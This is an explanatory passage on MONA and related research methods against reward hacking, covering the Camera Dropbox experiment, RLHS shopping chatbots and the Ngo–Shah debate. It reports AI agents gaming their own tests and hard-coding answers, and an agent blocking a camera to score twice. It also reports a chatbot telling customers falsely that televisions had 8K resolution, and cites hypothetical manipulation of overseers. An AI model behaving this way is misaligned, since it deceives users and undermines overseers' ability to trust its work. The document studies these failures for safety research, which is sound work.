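where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Training can therefore discover that an action with no immediate benefit pays off ten steps later. Much of the method's power comes from this, but it is also how agents find multi-step strategies that nobody intended.

MONA drops every term except r(i). On its own, this would produce an agent that takes whatever pays immediately and seldom finishes a long task. MONA therefore adds an approval term A(i), the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the work. The agent now maximises

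r(i) + A(i)

Suppose an agent designs the test for a new method and later earns a reward equal to the method's score on it. The method will score 0.6 on a demanding test and 1.0 on an easy one. The overseer can't tell the two designs apart and gives both an approval of 0.8. If later rewards count in full, ordinary training adds the score to the approval. The total is 1.4 for the demanding test and 1.8 for the easy one, so the agent learns to design easy tests. MONA rewards the design using only the approval, which is 0.8 for both, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the easy test. But if the overseer mistakenly gave the easy test 0.9, MONA would also teach the agent to design easy tests.

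Farquhar and colleagues prove the general point with a causal diagram. Training gives an agent an incentive to control something only if a causal path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action. Ordinary training allows such paths through every later situation and reward, while MONA ends them at the current step. Under MONA, the agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by making a bad action sound useful. It could also arrive at a reward hack that takes several steps if each step happened to look good to the overseer.

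### Writing tests and then code

In the first step of the main experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a programming problem in ordinary English and wrote ten tests for it, each with an input and the expected output. In the second step, it wrote a program to solve the problem. Another copy of Gemini scored each test on whether the input was allowed and the output was right, but not on whether the ten tests together covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

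The model could therefore cheat by writing tests that were correct but too easy. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, each with ten to twenty reliable tests of its own, and ran each training method ten times. The two methods used the same scores and differed only in that ordinary training also counted the program's score towards the earlier choice of tests.

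Both models improved at first. After 300 to 400 rounds of training, the ordinarily trained model was already writing narrower tests than the MONA model. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of every word in a text, it tested almost only single words, while the MONA model also tested whole phrases, single letters and a blank space.

By about round 500, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later its programs typically returned a fixed answer. It earned higher training scores than the MONA model but did badly on the reliable tests, where the MONA model did better. The MONA model had also tried easy tests during training, but it got no credit for making the next step easier.

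The scorer didn't account for coverage under either method, so MONA prevented the cheating without anyone having to notice it. But this omission was fairly harmless, since repetitive tests earned no extra credit. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that the model sometimes wrote programs that just listed the expected answer to each test, although the length penalty made this a poor strategy.

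MONA also prevented reward hacking in a second two-step task, involving loan applications. Neither task measures foresight over months, because each ended after two answers from a model, and the scorer judged tests it could have written itself.

### When the approval is noisy or learned

To study longer sequences, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a simulated four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. An agent has up to 50 moves and earns a point for each box it pushes into the hole, but the researchers want it to push in only one. A camera ends the round once it records a box falling in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

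The researchers based the approval for each action on how well a correctly behaving agent would do after it. With this accurate approval, an agent trained one step at a time behaved as intended, but hacking became more common as training counted more future rewards. The researchers then added random noise to the approval. The noisier it was, the more future rewards training had to count before the agent could do the task. But even with a lot of noise, the agent did well without hacking when training counted rewards over a certain number of steps. Very noisy approval was worse than none at preventing hacking, although without approval the agent needed to look further ahead to learn the task.

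This suggests that an overseer's foresight can be useful without being precise. However, the noise was as likely to be too high as too low, so the experiment did not test the effect of a consistent bias, such as the preference for quick returns among Rahmandad and Gary's players.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the calculated approval with a learned one. Heath trained one small model to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking, and used the difference between the two predictions as approval.

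| Training | Rounds with reward hacking | Rounds with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with calculated approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from results that Farquhar and colleagues had released, rather than training new agents. The third row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that seldom gets a box into the hole has few chances to score twice. The third row's run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath tried most settings only once. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring the hacking back.

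### Where the approval comes from

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to decide how much approval a step deserves, listed here roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer decides | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the plan herself and asks whether the step would help | The agent learns only steps that fit a plan she could carry out |
| She predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | She has to judge plans that she could not have produced |
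| She asks a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without warning her that it comes from cheating |
| She finishes the plan herself, in a simulation or in reality, and uses the result | The agent can steer her into completing a reward hack without realising it |
| The agent finishes the plan in a simulation, and she uses the result | The agent can learn any reward hack that also works in the simulation |
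| The agent finishes the plan in reality, and she uses the result | This is the same as ordinary training |

In the safest method, the overseer bases her approval of each possible action on how well an expert would do after it. If her estimates are correct, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. This method suits plans within her experience, but for a plan longer than any she has carried out, she may have no realistic idea of how she would finish it.

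Farquhar and colleagues used the second method in their two-step tasks and expect it to be the right choice in many cases, because evaluating a plan is usually easier than producing one. For a three-month programme, that is the assumption most in doubt. If the supervisor can't tell good programmes from bad ones, the agent will learn to produce whatever makes her rate a programme highly, such as a fluent proposal or visible progress in week two.

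Asking a better predictor could help. Developers can also collect approval before training starts, so a team could spend weeks researching a single decision. The methods that use actual outcomes lose much of MONA's protection. In one of the two-step tasks, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish the work and used the resulting score as approval. Reward hacking returned because the agent learned to steer the copy.

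### How large a step should be

Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable harm by itself. In the discussion of the post, Rohin Shah, one of MONA's developers, suggests that a step for an agent using a computer might contain around a hundred clicks or similar actions. He would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each step, so that if the agent opens the wrong page while booking a restaurant, the overseer can approve of going back.

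Following this advice, the supervisor might choose two-week steps, the length of the projects she knows. A shorter step reduces the amount of work she has to inspect, but she still has to predict just as far ahead. When the agent proposes, in month two of the X-ray programme, to delete the scans' dates, she has to realise that they will be needed in month six. If she doesn't, MONA will reward the deletion whether a step lasts a month or a day.

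Developers can also train an agent on the next few rewards instead of only the current one. This usually makes the agent more capable and reward hacking more likely, but there are exceptions. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small example in which an agent that considers one step scores 91 points and an agent that considers two steps scores minus 91. The second agent avoids a start that looks poor and misses the large reward that follows it.

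### Good plans that the overseer would reject

MONA also stops an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with the 2016 match between Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised only after the game that it was brilliant. An expert scoring each move as AlphaGo made it would have given this one a low score, and a program trained on those scores would have learned to avoid it.

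Ordinary training could safely reward baffling moves in Go because the rules define winning exactly. When the measure of success is flawed, a baffling move may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and an overseer can't always tell which. An agent could explain its strategy before the overseer scores it, which might keep her from rejecting some good ideas. But explanations also give the agent more ways to win approval for bad ones.

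The label-correcting programme is a milder case than move 37, because the supervisor could fully understand it and still underestimate it. How much performance is lost under MONA therefore depends on how often she fails to foresee the value of a good plan. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because people could usually find and fix those systems' reward hacks. They intended it for systems far more capable than people.

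### The dispute over short-sighted training

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, criticised this kind of training in 2020, before MONA existed, mainly because it discards useful information. If an agent sends an email, a supervisor using ordinary training can wait until the reply shows how good the email was, then reward the agent accordingly. In short-sighted training, she has to judge the email when it is sent. To train an agent to AlphaGo's level this way, she would have to understand the value of each move, whereas ordinary training needs only a rule for deciding who won.

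Ngo also doubted the safety benefit. For any approval function M, ordinary training on the reward

M(this action) − γ × M(the best next action)

has the same ideal behaviour as short-sighted training on M. Short-sighted training therefore need not produce an agent that thinks only in the short term. If the supervisor's approval depends on what she expects in week nine, an agent has to reason about week nine to predict it.

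This kind of training may also fail to prevent manipulation. Ngo imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. If she predicts it in detail, the propaganda may influence her, and if she doesn't, she may be unable to recognise a good opening.

Shah agreed that short-sighted training doesn't make an agent think short-sightedly, but replied that somebody has to predict long-term effects because nobody can wait 100 years to reward an action. Leaving these predictions to the agent would mean trusting it to choose what people consider good. Shah also argued that small mistakes in approval are less likely to encourage a disaster than small mistakes in a reward. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles because that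 raised its score. A person approving each action would not have allowed the circling.

Ngo accepted that training on plans lasting years would need some prediction, so the two agreed most about the longest plans. The need for prediction is less clear for a three-month plan, since a laboratory can wait three months for some results but not for every round of training. One compromise Ngo discussed is to wait until the work is finished and then score each action in light of what followed. Ngo noted that this makes manipulation easier, and the later experiment in which hacking returned when approval was based on outcomes supports that concern.

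The test-writing experiment answers part of Ngo's case, because MONA prevented cheating that ordinary training produced from the same scores. It doesn't show that MONA would still work well if the agent understood the task better than the overseer. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah also accept a related concern from Ngo's work, that an agent may have acquired unintended goals and could take a single step now that commits it to pursuing them later.

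### Judging after a simulated result

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, gave the evaluator hindsight instead. They studied shopping chatbots that know more about the products than their customers do. If customers rate the advice as soon as the conversation ends, a chatbot can earn higher ratings by making products sound suitable. One chatbot trained on such immediate ratings told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the three models on offer had 8K resolution, when none did.

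In the new method, a language model simulates what the customer buys and whether it meets their needs. The evaluator rates the advice only after seeing this simulated result. During training, a larger language model played both the customer and the evaluator. The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios, with half of them using each chatbot.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on simulated hindsight |
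|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret, based on returning the product | 64% | 23% |

The value of the decision was −1 if the product lacked the required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

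Customers liked the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. Inexperience probably doesn't explain this, since nearly everyone has shopped many times. The customers relied on information that the chatbot controlled, much as a supervisor relies on a proposal that the agent wrote. But their purchases were imaginary and they learned the result in the same session, so the study doesn't show how such training works over months.

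Farquhar and colleagues object that rewarding an agent in hindsight restores its incentive to manipulate later results. They would keep approval based on foresight and use other methods against deception within a single step. MONA and hindsight feedback address different failures. A false claim about a television takes one step, so MONA would not prevent it, but feedback given after the customer learns the truth would expose it.

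Simulated hindsight would be harder to use for a three-month programme. The chatbot's words could not change whether a television had 8K resolution, and Liang and colleagues kept those words out of that part of the simulation. But a simulation of the programme would have to run the agent's plan, so training could favour plans whose results the simulation overestimates. Whoever builds the simulation would also need to know what tends to happen in week nine, which the supervisor doesn't know. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long processes with many stages would need a more adaptive simulation.

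### From short tasks to long ones

Developers could also train an agent on shorter tasks with checkable results and rely on it to apply what it learned to longer ones. No one would then have to judge long plans during training. There is good evidence that skill can transfer this way. *h1* (2025) joined short mathematics problems into chains, rewarded only the final result and gradually lengthened the chains. The trained models also improved on harder problems from outside the training set. In *R-Horizon* (2025), training on joined problems instead of single ones raised scores on mathematics competition problems by 17.4 points when the problems were posed in pairs and by 7.5 points when they were posed singly.

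Work in 2026 extended this to agents. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent that first learned from long records split into pieces, then practised with longer and longer time limits. It did much better than comparable agents on very long tasks and also improved on other coding tasks. *Tev* (2026) introduced 1,170 training tasks in seven fields, with a check that rewards an agent for partial progress. A model trained on them also did well on command-line tasks outside its training data.

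Longer training examples help only up to a point. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), tripling the length of the examples raised successful attempts from 78 to 111, but lengthening them by another third added little. Improvement in one aspect of length also may not carry over to others. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap*, the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can read at once and its memory between sessions can vary independently.

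These results concern an agent's ability to complete tasks that a program can check. An overseer also needs to know whether the agent will make good choices where no check exists, such as which model to enlarge in week eight. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will then be good at designing new ones. If the existing tests don't reliably measure honesty, the training may teach the wrong thing. And without a way to judge the new designs, no one can directly measure whether the skill has transferred. Similarly, a laboratory could train an agent on thousands of two-week projects, but to find out whether its judgment is still good over three months, someone would have to run three-month programmes to the end or already be able to judge them in advance.
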